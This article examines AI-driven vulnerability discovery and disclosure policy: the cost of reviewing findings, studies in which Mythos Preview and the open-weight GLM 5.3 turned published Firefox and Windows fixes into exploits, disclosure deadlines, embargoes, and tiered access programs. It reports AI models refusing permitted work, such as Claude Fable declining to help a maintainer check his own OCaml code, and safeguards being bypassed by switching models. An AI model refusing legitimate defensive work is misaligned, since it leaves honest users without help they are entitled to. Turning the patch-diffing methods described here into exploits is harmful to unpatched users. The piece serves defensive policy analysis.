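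Stenberg's talk quotes an example from the security company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business application cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. At half an hour each, the engineers' review cost $128,000, before any findings were fixed. A free scan would have cut the total cost by a quarter of one percent. On this argument, the dispute over who may use Mythos concerns the cheapest part of the process, and the effort would do more good if it went into paying people to review and fix the findings.

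But a maintainer who has the tool can reduce the other work too. She can tell the model which parts of the library outsiders can reach and what her project counts as a vulnerability, and have it discard far-fetched cases before anyone writes them up. She can also have it draft a fix and run the project's own tests. She can scan when she has time to deal with the findings, and they don't have to wait for a reviewer at Anthropic. Garrity estimated in June that Anthropic's review queue would take about 2.4 years to clear. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he asked how many of those flaws attackers would find first. The number of candidates has grown by almost 15,000 since then.

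Curl is a fairly good test of this reply, and the result is mixed. Its maintainers already use AI code analyzers and AI reviewers, which are good tools though not the restricted ones, and they are still overwhelmed. A maintainer's own scan doesn't stop ten people a day from sending in theirs, but it could leave strangers less to find later if she has time to fix what it turns up. Direct access to a stronger model therefore looks most useful to projects whose maintainers have some time to spare, and least useful to the image library.

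Anthropic seems to have reached a similar view. It recommends its scanning service to projects that already keep up with verified reports of serious flaws, and it promises in its disclosure policy, *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities*, to pace reports to what maintainers can handle. Starting in January 2027, the policy shortens the deadline for serious flaws to 30 days, which will be hard on the projects that are slowest to respond.

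Funding maintainers would address the shortage more directly, but the money is very unevenly spread. According to an Association for Computing Machinery publication, the Linux Foundation took in $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, which relies on volunteers and sponsors, took in $2.4 million. The same publication argues that restricting the strongest security models to trusted users probably won't help, since general-purpose models keep improving. In August Anthropic committed $35 million to open source security, but as credits for using its models. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) points out that credits only help projects that already have people to use them.

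## How attackers use published fixes

In 2026, AI models became able to turn a published fix into a working exploit within hours, often before users could install the update. This matters for the debate over restriction because approved users of restricted models are producing far more fixes than before, and attackers can read those fixes without approval.

### Why a fix points to the flaw

Suppose the image library has 50,000 lines of code. An attacker looking for a zero-day has to search all of them, but one who compares the code before and after a fix (*patch diffing*) only has to study the dozen lines that changed. The attacker still has to write the exploit, which used to be the hard part.

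Mozilla develops Firefox in the open, so it can't hide a fix until the update ships, the way makers of closed software can. It disguises fixes by describing them in the public code as ordinary improvements. According to Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026) in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, Mozilla also keeps the matching bug reports private until most users have updated. Attackers can therefore see the changed code but not the report that explains the bug.

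Patch diffing was once slow work for a small number of specialists, which gave users time to update. *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits* (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026), a study by Anthropic, gives examples of the older pace. The WannaCry worm struck in 2017, 59 days after Microsoft released the patch that would have stopped it. In 2023 a public exploit for Citrix Bleed, a flaw in widely used networking equipment, appeared after about two weeks. The security company Mandiant studied 25 flaws in 2020 and found that 16 took a month or more to exploit.

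WannaCry is a weaker example than it looks, because its exploit came from the US National Security Agency, not from the patch. A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers leaked the exploit a month after the patch came out, so the 59 days mostly show how long people left their machines unpatched. By Mandiant's figures, attackers exploited nine of the 25 flaws within a month, so users who updated slowly were taking a risk even then.

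### What Mythos Preview did with 39 patches

Xiao and colleagues tested how much faster AI models could do this work. They used 18 security fixes that Mozilla shipped for Firefox's JavaScript engine in February and March 2026, and 21 fixes to the Windows kernel from January and February.

For Firefox, each model worked without internet access. It received the published code change, the name of the affected component, Mozilla's severity rating, and two builds of the engine, from before and after the fix. The researchers withheld Mozilla's advisory and the private bug report. They also removed the *regression test*, a small program that developers add with a fix to catch the bug if it returns, because it can show how to trigger the bug.

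Windows is closed source, so for those flaws the models received the old and new versions of the compiled program, an automatic reconstruction of the code, a comparison showing which functions had changed, and Microsoft's public advisory. All 21 flaws could let someone with a limited account on a machine take full control of it.

The models had three attempts at each flaw. The researchers recorded a crash if the model could trigger the flaw on demand, and an exploit if it could use the flaw to read a protected file (Firefox) or gain full control (Windows). They compared Mythos Preview with several of Anthropic's public models, whose safeguards they had switched off. Opus 4.8 did best among the public models.

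| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Firefox: crashes, out of 18 | 11 | 14 |
| Firefox: working exploits, out of 18 | 2 | 8 |
| Windows: crashes, out of 21 | 15 | 18 |
| Windows: full exploits, out of 21 | 0 | 8 |

Mythos Preview produced its first Firefox exploit in just under an hour and all eight in about 12 hours. Mozilla released the corrected browser 18 days after the fix for that first flaw became public, and the median delay across the 18 patches was 19 days. An attacker with the model could have spent more than two weeks attacking people who had no update to install.

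Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* reports that the slowest of the eight Windows exploits took about 5.7 hours. Together they cost $15,700 in model time, or roughly $2,000 each. Windows Autopatch, a Microsoft service that manages updates for businesses, typically takes seven days to offer a patch to 90% of devices and doesn't force a restart until day 11. Microsoft had rated 14 of the 21 flaws as less likely or unlikely to be exploited. Mythos Preview caused a crash with 13 of those and built a full exploit for one rated "unlikely," a flaw that a busy IT department would probably have patched later.

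These results fall short of a real attack. Mythos Preview failed to exploit more than half of the flaws in both tests, and the reported times cover only its fastest attempts. The Firefox exploits worked against the JavaScript engine running on its own, but in the real browser the sandbox would still have confined the attacker. The Windows exploits require an account on the machine. Xiao and colleagues also point out that an attacker has to find victims, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

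Still, the study strengthens the case for restricting exploit writing in particular. A published fix shows roughly where the flaw was, and a public model could trigger most of the flaws that Mythos Preview could. But Mythos Preview was far better at turning them into exploits, so keeping it from the public in June 2026 probably protected people who hadn't yet updated.

### An open-weight model against six versions of Firefox

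By October, attackers could download a model that did similar work. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) describes Epoch AI's tests of GLM 5.3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in August. For each version of Firefox, the researchers gave the model simple tools and only the information that was public on the day of that version's release. KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), a German account of the full study, adds that the opening instruction was to look for fixes that had not yet reached the stable release. The model then worked without help towards its goal, a web page that would copy a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded.

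GLM 5.3 succeeded against all six versions that were current between September 17 and October 26. It had up to 48 hours for each attempt, and the fastest success took 12 hours. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing. None of the companies hosting the model, including Z.ai, blocked the work. The researchers had described the task as a security exercise, but they otherwise behaved as an attacker would.

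The $1,000 is a small part of the more than $100,000 that Epoch AI spent on Firefox, which included early tests and building a realistic environment cut off from the internet. A criminal starting from nothing would have to pay for some of that, though perhaps not for the offline environment, which kept the model from seeing later information. Criminals could reuse their preparation against each new release.

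The published fixes were not enough for the most recent versions of Firefox. They led the model to a flaw that gave it limited control of the browser, but Firefox's other protections kept it from reaching the file until it used a separate, unpublished flaw. According to KIberblick, the model found the unpublished flaw again in every attempt. Epoch AI reported it to Mozilla, which fixed it in Firefox 159 on October 27. The researchers haven't established whether similar attacks work against that version, but they expect them to be considerably harder.

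That unpublished flaw counts against the claim that a head start lets defenders clear out old flaws. According to *Патч Firefox теперь подсказывает хакерам, как ломать старые версии* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report on Mozilla's plans, Mozilla had been searching Firefox with the strongest models from Anthropic and OpenAI since February. After eight months, a weaker model could still reliably find a flaw that Mozilla had not fixed. However, fixing that one flaw was probably enough to stop the attack from working on the newest versions.

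The same approach failed against Chrome, even though Epoch AI spent around $100,000 on the attempt. Ament and colleagues don't consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe, since better instructions or a stronger open-weight model might succeed. They also make no claim about whether open-weight models favor attackers or defenders overall.

GLM 5.3 succeeded in six of six attempts and Mythos Preview in eight of 18, but these results do not show that GLM 5.3 writes better exploits, because the tests differed. Anthropic's researchers assigned each model a particular flaw. In Epoch AI's test, GLM 5.3 could look through all the unreleased fixes and pick the most promising, although it had to defeat the whole browser. Epoch AI's test was more realistic in letting the model choose, as a real attacker can.

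### More fixes to choose from

Attackers can choose which published fixes to exploit, so they do better with more fixes to try, even if none is easier to exploit than before. Opus 4.8 turned two of the 18 Firefox fixes into exploits. If an attacker's model had the same one-in-nine chance with any fix, independently of the others, the chance of getting at least one exploit from *n* fixes would be 1 − (8/9)ⁿ, which is about 30% with three fixes and about 90% with twenty. Real fixes vary widely in how hard they are to exploit, and one exploit is often only part of an attack.

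Antipov reports that between February and October Mozilla shipped more than seven times as many security fixes for Firefox as in the same period of 2025. In the last week of October, Firefox 159 had 167 security patches and a Chrome update had 52 (Arghire, 2026, *Chrome and Firefox Updates Patch Over 200 Vulnerabilities*). Mozilla rated 108 of the Firefox vulnerabilities as high severity and none as critical, according to Security NEXT's *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開* (2026), a Japanese news report. The Firefox total can't be compared directly with older ones, because Mozilla used to group the memory errors it found internally under one CVE number and now publishes an advisory for each.

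Mozilla has found signs that GLM 5.3 can exploit some of the fixes for flaws that stronger models discovered. This is a weakness in any restriction on a bug-finding model. After an approved company finds a flaw with Mythos and the fix goes into public code, an attacker with a downloaded model can use the fix to locate the flaw. Barry measures how far GLM 5.3 trails the best closed models in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, but an attacker doesn't need to match those models when a published fix already shows where the flaw is.

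It doesn't follow that defenders should leave flaws alone. Let *a* be the chance that an attacker's model would find and exploit a flaw unaided, and *b* the larger chance that it could do so with the fix to study. If nobody repairs the flaw, it stays open for *T* weeks, until somebody would have removed it anyway. If defenders repair it now, a user is exposed for the *g* weeks until the fix reaches him, but to a better-informed attacker. The repair lowers that user's risk if

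*b* × *g* < *a* × *T*

If *a* is 5%, *b* is 40% and the flaw would otherwise have survived for a year, the repair helps anyone who gets it within about six and a half weeks. The browser that uses the image library gets the fix in a little over two weeks, so its users gain a lot. The hospital needs about six weeks and barely gains. The security cameras never receive the fix, so their owners are worse off than if nobody had found the flaw. I made these numbers up. As open-weight models improve, *a* should rise, making it worse each month to leave flaws alone.

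By this reasoning, Mozilla is well placed, because Firefox downloads its own updates and the patch gap is short. Bobby Holley, Firefox's chief technology officer, said in April that defenders "finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). According to Antipov, Mozilla still believes that early access let it find many deep flaws before attackers had comparable tools. Software that updates slowly has less to gain. Epoch AI's researchers worry most about router firmware and phones, where updates often take weeks or months. Xiao and colleagues worry most about medical devices and industrial control systems.

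*vulnerability embargos are dead* (jericho, 2026) explains that if two vendors have the same flaw and one releases its fix early, outsiders can study the fix and work out that the other vendor's product is still vulnerable. A browser company with access to Mythos might fix its own copy of the image library before the library's maintainers are ready, and so expose everyone else who uses it. This could happen without any restriction on access to Mythos, but it is more likely when only some of the companies that ship the code can search it with the best tool.

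### Releasing faster

The most direct response is to shorten the wait. Mozilla moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly to a roughly weekly schedule. In July it called a faster schedule for the main versions an "experiment," according to TechSpot's *Firefox is switching to a faster release schedule* (2026), and it adopted that schedule in September. MDN's *Firefox 160 release notes for developers (Stable)* (2026) list a release date of November 10, two weeks after Firefox 159. Chrome also ships updates every week now.

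Ament and colleagues doubt that weekly updates are fast enough, since they had exploits in under two days. A fix that enters the code at a random moment waits three and a half days on average for a weekly release, even without testing. Antipov notes that browsers need several days of testing before release and that users don't always install updates immediately.

For a small open source project, the wait is harder to shorten. The image library's maintainers could publish a release on the day they accept a fix, which would save two weeks but leave no time to catch mistakes. The browser company, the hospital and the camera maker would still have to adopt the new version, and Axios points out that many updates require downtime. Weekly releases would give the hospital more to test, and it might well skip some of them.

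Users also need to know when an update is urgent. Nick Craig-Wood, who maintains the file-copying program rclone, received about 20 security reports through GitHub in the project's first ten years and more than 40 in one month this summer. He says GitHub used to assign CVE numbers in two or three days and now takes three to four weeks (quoted in Willison, 2026), so he publishes fixes before the numbers arrive. An attacker can read those fixes immediately, while a company that relies on CVE records to choose its updates may not notice them for a month. Android users were exposed to Bad Binder for similar reasons.

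### Keeping fixes quiet

Mozilla has also resumed withholding its regression tests until the fix ships. Anthropic's study suggests that this offers limited protection against the strongest models, because Mythos Preview still triggered 14 of the 18 flaws even though the researchers had removed those tests. GLM 5.3 also identified security fixes that Mozilla had described as ordinary improvements. Hiding the tests might slow weaker models, but neither study measured by how much.

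Epoch AI's researchers advise projects to keep the whole fix private until it is ready to ship, and to avoid publishing fixes at the same time for flaws that an attacker could combine. Mozilla is planning to schedule fixes for different layers of its browser's protection so that their patch gaps don't overlap, because an attacker usually needs a separate flaw for each layer. An attacker would then learn about only one of the flaws he needs and would have to find the other himself. Mozilla hasn't set a date and doesn't want the scheme to slow down repairs. The plan would have made Epoch AI's attacks harder, but probably not impossible, since GLM 5.3 found its second flaw without a published fix.

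Secrecy is harder on a volunteer project than on Mozilla. Fewer people review a private fix, and the Linux distributions that package the library can't prepare an update for code they haven't seen. Tom's Hardware's *Standard 90-day vulnerability disclosure policy is likely dead thanks to AI* reports that two Linux flaws, Copy Fail and Dirty Frag, became public in the spring before most distributions had patches. Both flaws let an ordinary user gain administrator access. Running a private process also takes time that some maintainers don't have. Curl stopped handling minor flaws privately in the same week that Mozilla was planning to keep more of its work private.

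In April, Willy Tarreau, a longtime Linux kernel developer, described a method that takes less work on a mailing list for open source security. Tarreau removes unnecessary detail from the description of a fix, adds the fix to the public code and issues a release straight away. This removes most of the wait between fix and release without a long private stage. But users learn less from the description about why the update matters, and GLM 5.3's results suggest that an attacker's model does not need the description.

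### Thirty days instead of ninety

*Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) also shortens Anthropic's deadlines for flaws reported from January 1, 2027. Maintainers will have 30 days instead of 90 to fix a high- or critical-severity flaw before Anthropic publishes it, and 45 days for less serious flaws. If they don't respond, Anthropic will aim to bring in an outside coordinator after 15 days instead of 30. Once a patch is available, Anthropic will wait 30 days instead of 45 before sharing full technical details.

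Anthropic's reason is that the old deadline assumed people fixed flaws at human speed and that different people seldom found the same flaw. It says it now sees more rediscovery as models improve. Security researcher Himanshu Anand also says, in The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, that the 90-day window assumed whoever found a bug was probably the only person who had.

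A shorter deadline helps users if it makes maintainers work faster, but harms them if maintainers miss it. The image library needs six weeks for a fix and two more for a release. It would finish with a month to spare under the 90-day rule, but under the 30-day rule Anthropic could publish the flaw almost four weeks before users had anything to install.

Well-known projects can miss a 30-day deadline as well. In August, the security team Wiz Research used AI models to find flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites. The flaws allowed an attacker without an account to run code on sites built with WordPress or Drupal. According to the team's timeline, which Willison reproduces, Wiz reported the flaws on August 24, PHP acknowledged them on September 21, and patched versions came out on October 21. A strict 30-day deadline would have expired on September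 23, two days after PHP acknowledged the report and four weeks before anyone could install a fix.

Anthropic's policy has some flexibility. The company will agree to a longer schedule when a flaw is in software that is hard to update or when fixing it requires changing a technical standard. The deadlines don't apply to AI findings that no person has reviewed, such as those Anthropic's scanning service sent to curl. Anthropic also promises to include a patch or workaround where it can. It admits that the shorter deadlines may put more pressure on maintainers, and a maintainer whose only problem is lack of time doesn't clearly qualify for an extension.

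### Whether embargoes still work

Some maintainers think the private stage is failing altogether. Anil Madhavapeddy, a computer scientist at Cambridge and a core maintainer of the programming language OCaml, shared a security patch for discussion in August. He would normally expect a few days of discussion and a release within a week or two. About ten minutes after he shared the patch, his website was receiving requests that tested for that type of flaw. He then found that his own AI agents could rediscover the flaw from a rough description. Claude Fable refused the task, even though he was checking his own code, so he used DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model. The refusal would not have stopped an attacker who made the same switch.

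Madhavapeddy concludes that "just the rumour of a security issue" now seems enough for attackers to work from, and that open source projects will have to change how they respond (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*). InfoQ's *AI Agents Are Disrupting Open Source Security Disclosure* (2026) describes his remedy as faster patching and releases. His experiment with the agents is better evidence than the requests to his website, because automated scanners constantly test websites for common flaws and the timing could be a coincidence. Since he had already made the patch public, the episode shows the danger of discussing fixes in the open more than the failure of secrecy.

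Jeremy Stanley, writing on the same mailing list as Tarreau, was tempted to assume that other people could easily find any flaw a researcher had found with a language model, and to stop handling such flaws under embargo. Tarreau agreed that embargoes "now play against security," because users remain exposed while the maintainers wait. He thought a determined attacker could find the same flaw by running a small model many times, so a bigger model mainly saves time. According to a later message on the list, the maintainers of the Linux kernel and of several programs that run the internet's address system seemed by May to be moving away from embargoes for such flaws too.

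After hearing objections, Stanley set out the case against his own idea. Public AI services are slow and expensive, he wrote, so saying that anyone could easily repeat a discovery may only mean that anyone could find any flaw with enough time and money. He settled on avoiding embargoes unless necessary. jericho argues that people were breaking embargoes long before AI, sometimes because a third party found the same flaw and chose to publish it.

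The dispute over embargoes also applies to restricted access, since both rely on defenders knowing about a flaw before attackers do. If Tarreau is right about small models, withholding a large one delays attackers only a little. Anthropic has accepted part of this argument by shortening its deadlines, but a deadline starts only when a maintainer receives the report, so shorter deadlines don't speed up the findings still waiting in Anthropic's review queue.

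## Who gets access to the restricted models

Restricting a model gives defenders a head start only if they can use it, or somebody uses it for them, before attackers have something similar. For the first six months, access to Anthropic's Mythos models went mainly to about 200 organizations that Anthropic considered critical, and most small projects depended on somebody else scanning their code. By December 2026, a volunteer maintainer could apply for access by showing identification and paying for a subscription.

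### Anthropic's three tiers

Project Glasswing began in April with about 50 partners and in June added about 150 more from over 15 countries, including power, water and healthcare organizations. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), a successful attack on any partner's code could be catastrophic, and the company estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Anthropic also predicted that hundreds of thousands of organizations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools, at least a thousand times as many as it had admitted to the project.

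A separate scheme, the Cyber Verification Program, let vetted security professionals use Anthropic's ordinary Opus and Sonnet models with fewer refusals. On October 6 the company merged the two, as it announced in Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026). Every approved applicant now gets the Mythos models, and the tiers differ in how much hacking the safeguards allow. The company's help page, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, sets out the terms:

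| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | Organizations and individuals, including maintainers | Organizations that test systems by attacking them with permission | Organizations authorized to test systems such as power grids |
| Main work allowed | Investigating break-ins, analyzing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorized attacks and writing exploits | Research into the most dangerous techniques |
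| Users per organization | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Main checks | Identity, a description of the work, secure logins | Also background checks, controlled devices and proof of testing experience | Also a detailed review together with the US government |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, currently longer | None |

Glasswing's existing partners move into Specialized Access. Everyone enrolled must let Anthropic retain their data so that it can look for misuse, though some organizations are exempt. By default, people review the cases that Anthropic's automated checks flag. Some activities, such as extortion and mass destruction of data, are prohibited in every tier. Anthropic can narrow or withdraw anyone's access at its discretion.

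Anthropic tested the access tiers on simulated attacks with many stages. Todd reports in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part* that the public model's safeguards blocked every trial at the first prompt. Defense Access blocked 46 of 50. Red Team Access blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same success rate as with no safeguards. Anyone who stole a Red Team account would therefore have a nearly unrestricted model, which explains the background checks. The test doesn't show how often Defense Access would block a smaller request, such as turning one published fix into an exploit.

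### OpenAI's two tiers

OpenAI started with Trusted Access for Cyber, which offered verified defenders its general model with safeguards suited to security work. By June it had arranged this access for agencies in Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and for European Union institutions. In August it added two tiers to Daybreak, its wider security program, and described them in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026).

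Daybreak Blue is for most defensive work, including finding vulnerabilities and checking patches. It removes the filters that screen security requests to the general model, though the model itself can still refuse. Daybreak Red adds models that OpenAI trained specifically for hacking and to refuse less often. Individuals can apply for either tier, while Anthropic admits them only to its lowest tier. OpenAI verifies identity, monitors use and requires applicants to attest that their work is authorized. Since September 1, individual users have also needed a hardware security key, a small device that confirms each login.

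OpenAI measured how often its models complied with advanced requests, such as bypassing a login or combining several exploits:

| Model and access | Share of advanced requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, public | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One of OpenAI's sample requests was for a tool that decrypts a Mac user's browser cookies without triggering the system's password prompts. Only GPT-5.6-Cyber complied. Criminals use such tools to take over accounts, and authorized testers need them to imitate criminals, so neither complying nor refusing is obviously wrong.

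A maintainer with Blue access may not miss much. In one OpenAI test, which involved finding and reporting flaws in a project, GPT-5.6 Sol beat the specialized model, partly because its reports were more detailed. The specialized model did better in another test, which rewarded finding severe new flaws and proving them with exploits. Since early November, Red has also included GPT-6 Cyber. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, names Mozilla, Cisco and Palo Alto Networks among its users.

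### Routes for a small project

The image library's two maintainers could run a restricted model themselves, let somebody else run it on their code, or simply receive reports. These leave them with very different amounts of control and work:

| Route | Who runs the model | Who checks the findings first | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access or Daybreak Blue | The maintainers | The maintainers | Identity checks, cost and time |
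| Anthropic's OSS Scanner | Anthropic | The maintainers | Suits projects that already keep up with reports |
| OpenAI's Patch the Planet | Researchers whom OpenAI funds | Those researchers | Few places |
| Ordinary disclosure | Anthropic or one of its partners | Usually outside reviewers or the partner | Waiting |

To get Defense Access, an individual maintainer needs a paid plan and a government photo ID, and may need to take a live selfie. She must also describe her security work, turn on multi-factor authentication and agree to data retention. Approval covers only her, so a colleague has to apply separately unless they apply as an organization. From December 15 she will also need a phishing-resistant login method and will no longer be able to use long-lived access keys, which could be inconvenient if she runs scans from a script. Anthropic's cheapest paid plan doesn't include Mythos, so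 on that plan she would have to buy extra credits to use it.

In April, Anthropic directed maintainers to another program, Claude for Open Source, if they wanted access. Its announcement gave no criteria or number of places.

Core maintainers can apply through a public code repository to have Anthropic scan their project for free with OSS Scanner. According to Anthropic's *OSS Scanner*, the company chooses projects much as Google's free fuzzing service does and gives weight to whether they process files from strangers, so the image library would probably qualify. Brand-new projects and copies of existing ones usually don't.

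The maintainers can tell Anthropic which inputs an attacker might control and how they rate severity. They then receive a first batch of reports and periodic updates, and can pause them at any time. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a check of an early version. Professional testers assessed 97 high- and critical-severity findings from 48 projects. They judged 85 fit to report and 11 real but duplicates of known problems, and they rejected one.

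Curl accepted only five of its 45 reports as vulnerabilities. This doesn't contradict the testers' results, because they saw only the highest-rated findings, while curl received every finding in a program that had been heavily searched. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation was happier than curl's maintainers. He told Pogorelec that Anthropic's reports were at least as good as those from people, and that an attached exploit lets an engineer verify a flaw at once. OpenSSL has paid engineers to do that, but the image library does not.

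Patch the Planet, which OpenAI founded in June with the security firm Trail of Bits, comes closest to supplying the labor that small projects lack. According to OpenAI's *Daybreak* (2026), funded researchers first ask maintainers what they want. The researchers then confirm the flaws, remove duplicates and test patches before sending anything. Projects also get ChatGPT subscriptions, credits for their own development work and conditional access to OpenAI's scanning tool, Codex Security. An initial five-day effort produced hundreds of issues to review and dozens of accepted patches.

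More than 30 projects had signed up by the launch, including curl, Go and Python, compared with about 1,300 in Google's fuzzing service in 2025. Adding skilled people is much harder than adding machine time, so an obscure library may wait a long time for this kind of help.

The maintainers don't need to apply for anything if a partner scans the library. But Anthropic initially required partners to keep their findings inside Glasswing. On its face, that rule would have stopped the browser company from telling the image library's maintainers about the overflow. Quartz (2026) reported in May that Anthropic had relaxed the rule to let partners share findings with maintainers and the public if they followed responsible disclosure. Some partners had asked for secrecy because they feared that attackers would target them.

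At Glasswing's launch, Anthropic gave $2.5 million to two open source security programs through the Linux Foundation and $1.5 million to the Apache Software Foundation, a large sum compared with Apache's yearly income. But it committed up to $100 million in model credits at the same time, 25 times as much as the cash, and its later $35 million fund also consists of credits. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), that fund supports organizations that help maintainers and starts with a small number of larger grants. The image library would therefore benefit only through an intermediary.

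Neither company appears to publish how many individual maintainers have applied, how many it has refused or how many are waiting. The only public sign of a queue is Anthropic's remark that high demand is slowing Red Team reviews. The two-day target for Defense Access is encouraging, but it doesn't show how many maintainers the route has reached.

### The June shutdown

All of these routes depend on a company that can switch its models off, and in June 2026 an export order forced Anthropic to do so. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, trace the order to reports that somebody had found a way around Fable's safeguards. The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which notifies a particular company that it needs a license. Because the requirement applied to Anthropic, customers lost access at the same time, whichever cloud provider they used. They had no notice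 and usually no claim under their contracts, and the government had published no criteria that would have let them anticipate the order.

Suppose one of the image library's maintainers lives in Portugal. She would have lost Fable on June 12, and the later exemption for trusted partners using Mythos would not have helped her. International access to Fable returned 19 days later, on July 1, with tighter safeguards. If she had been using the model to repair the overflow, she would still have had the report, the malformed image and any code already written, but she could not have asked it for another patch or used it to check the first one. Access to a model is therefore easier to take away than scan results, though a project that only receives reports has less control over when and how anyone scans it.

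Alex Stamos, who organized the protest letter, told Axios that the government had "set a precedent that American models can't do defensive security research." That was too strong, since the models soon came back, but the government did show that it could interrupt the research. Woodward and Rogoyski compare the models to GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and kept the ability to deny it, and that possibility was enough to make Europe build its own system. A maintainer who can't build a frontier model can still keep a copy of an open-weight one. Woodward and Rogoyski also caution that losing access is mostly a future danger, because basic security failings still account for most successful break-ins.

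### An earlier attempt to control hacking tools

In 2013 the 41 governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls on weapons and goods with both civilian and military uses, agreed to control exports of tools for "intrusion software." They were mainly worried about companies selling spyware to repressive governments. They defined intrusion software, roughly, as software that evades monitoring or defeats a computer's protections to take data or change how programs run. The controls applied to systems for creating, delivering and operating such software, and to the technology for developing it.

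An honest researcher's exploit also fits that definition. Published software such as AFL was exempt, and a researcher could publish an exploit for everyone, attackers included, without a license. But a researcher who privately explained an exploit to a foreign software maker was sharing controlled technology and might need a license. The rules therefore discouraged coordinated disclosure in particular.

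When the US government proposed its own version of the Wassenaar export controls in 2015, security companies and researchers objected strongly. Google warned that it might need thousands of licenses to discuss flaws with its staff and outside researchers. The government withdrew the draft and went back to negotiate. In December 2017 the Wassenaar members exempted technology exchanged to disclose vulnerabilities or respond to attacks. American rules with such exemptions took effect only in 2022.

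The 2017 Wassenaar exemption depended on what people were doing, and nobody had to apply for it. Anthropic's and OpenAI's programs depend mostly on who is asking, which puts more work on honest users. Companies that host models have a reason to consider identity, though, because a request to demonstrate an overflow can look the same whether it comes from the library's maintainer or an attacker. Unlike the Wassenaar governments, these companies also have a record of what each user asked for.

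Governments have had little success controlling software that people can copy. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s but largely gave up by 2000, after academic papers and open source code had spread the technology. Woodward and Rogoyski point out that the June order instead controlled access to a running service. A government can enforce that kind of restriction much more easily, at least against the company that runs the service.

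### The case for differential access

Policy researchers call the idea behind these programs *differential access*, which means shaping who gets a powerful tool, and when, so that defenders gain more than attackers. Refusing dangerous requests is only half of it, because the developer is also supposed to choose useful defenders and help them use the tool. The idea comes in three forms:

- **Promoting access.** The developer offers a tool widely and encourages defenders to adopt it. This suits models that add little to what attackers can already do.
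- **Managing access.** The developer gives verified users more than the public gets and watches how they use it. Defense Access and Daybreak Blue work roughly this way.
- **Denying by default.** Only a few organizations get the tool, after close vetting. Glasswing began this way, and Specialized Access still largely works like it.

The developer considers how much harm the model could do, how well a user can protect it, and how many other people depend on that user's software. Admitting the browser company makes sense by these criteria because its repairs protect millions of people and its engineers can keep an account secure.

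The image library's code may reach as many people through the browser as Glasswing's partners do, but the two volunteers who maintain it have little money for security and can't provide background checks or managed devices. For such projects, the reasoning favors scanning their code for them over giving them an unrestricted model.

Anthropic makes a related argument for giving people a model's results without the model, since someone who can prompt Mythos might steer it toward an attack. Since August, large business customers have been able to scan their own code with Mythos 5 through Anthropic's Claude Security product without prompting the model directly. This works well for private code. But anyone can copy the image library, and a list of its flaws would help an attacker, so Anthropic still needs to know who is asking. Delivering the results only to the project's real maintainers, as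 OSS Scanner is supposed to do, mostly solves this problem.

### Objections and replies

Critics say the programs favor large firms. O’Shei agrees that a head start is useful but argues that it protects companies that can afford compliance, while the independent maintainers whose code they use are left exposed to automated vulnerability discovery. Security startups also need separate approval for each service that uses the restricted model on a client's behalf, and Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model.

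Anthropic replies that it always intended to widen access, and by October it had. Individuals no longer need a corporate sponsor, and larger partners also scan open source code. But the Cyber Verification Program did not include Mythos until October 6, six months after Glasswing began and some weeks after Z.ai released GLM 5.3, the open-weight model that later exploited Firefox. A maintainer who joined then had already lost much of the head start. Admitting her in April would also have been risky, since Anthropic said as late as June that no developer it knew of had safeguards strong enough to release such a model to everyone.

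Models also refuse requests from honest researchers. An October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* lists finding flaws in one's own code as something any user may do. Yet the company also says its public models' safeguards block "most cyber work," and in August Claude Fable refused to help Anil Madhavapeddy check his own OCaml code. Even approved users should expect some mistaken blocks. OpenAI says security researchers also complained of persistent refusals from GPT-5.5-Cyber, a model it had already reserved for people it trusted.

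Verification is meant to solve this, and OpenAI's rise from 57.3% to 95.0% suggests that a company can reduce refusals quickly when it wants to. But some contributors work under pseudonyms and won't send a passport photo, and others may hesitate to let a company retain details of flaws they haven't fixed. Anthropic may also turn down organizations in countries where somebody could force them to hand over their access. If it judges individuals the same way, a maintainer in such a country could be refused for reasons unrelated to her conduct, even if her library ships in American browsers.

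The hardest complaint to answer is about the limits on outside study. Anthropic says Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, more than 33,000 of them of high or critical severity. According to Todd, the figure comes from a survey of only some partners, and fewer than half of those disclosed how many flaws they had patched. Anthropic has published more about its own open source reports than most companies would. Partners have good reasons to keep unfixed flaws secret, but they could still publish totals and repair times without identifying individual flaws.

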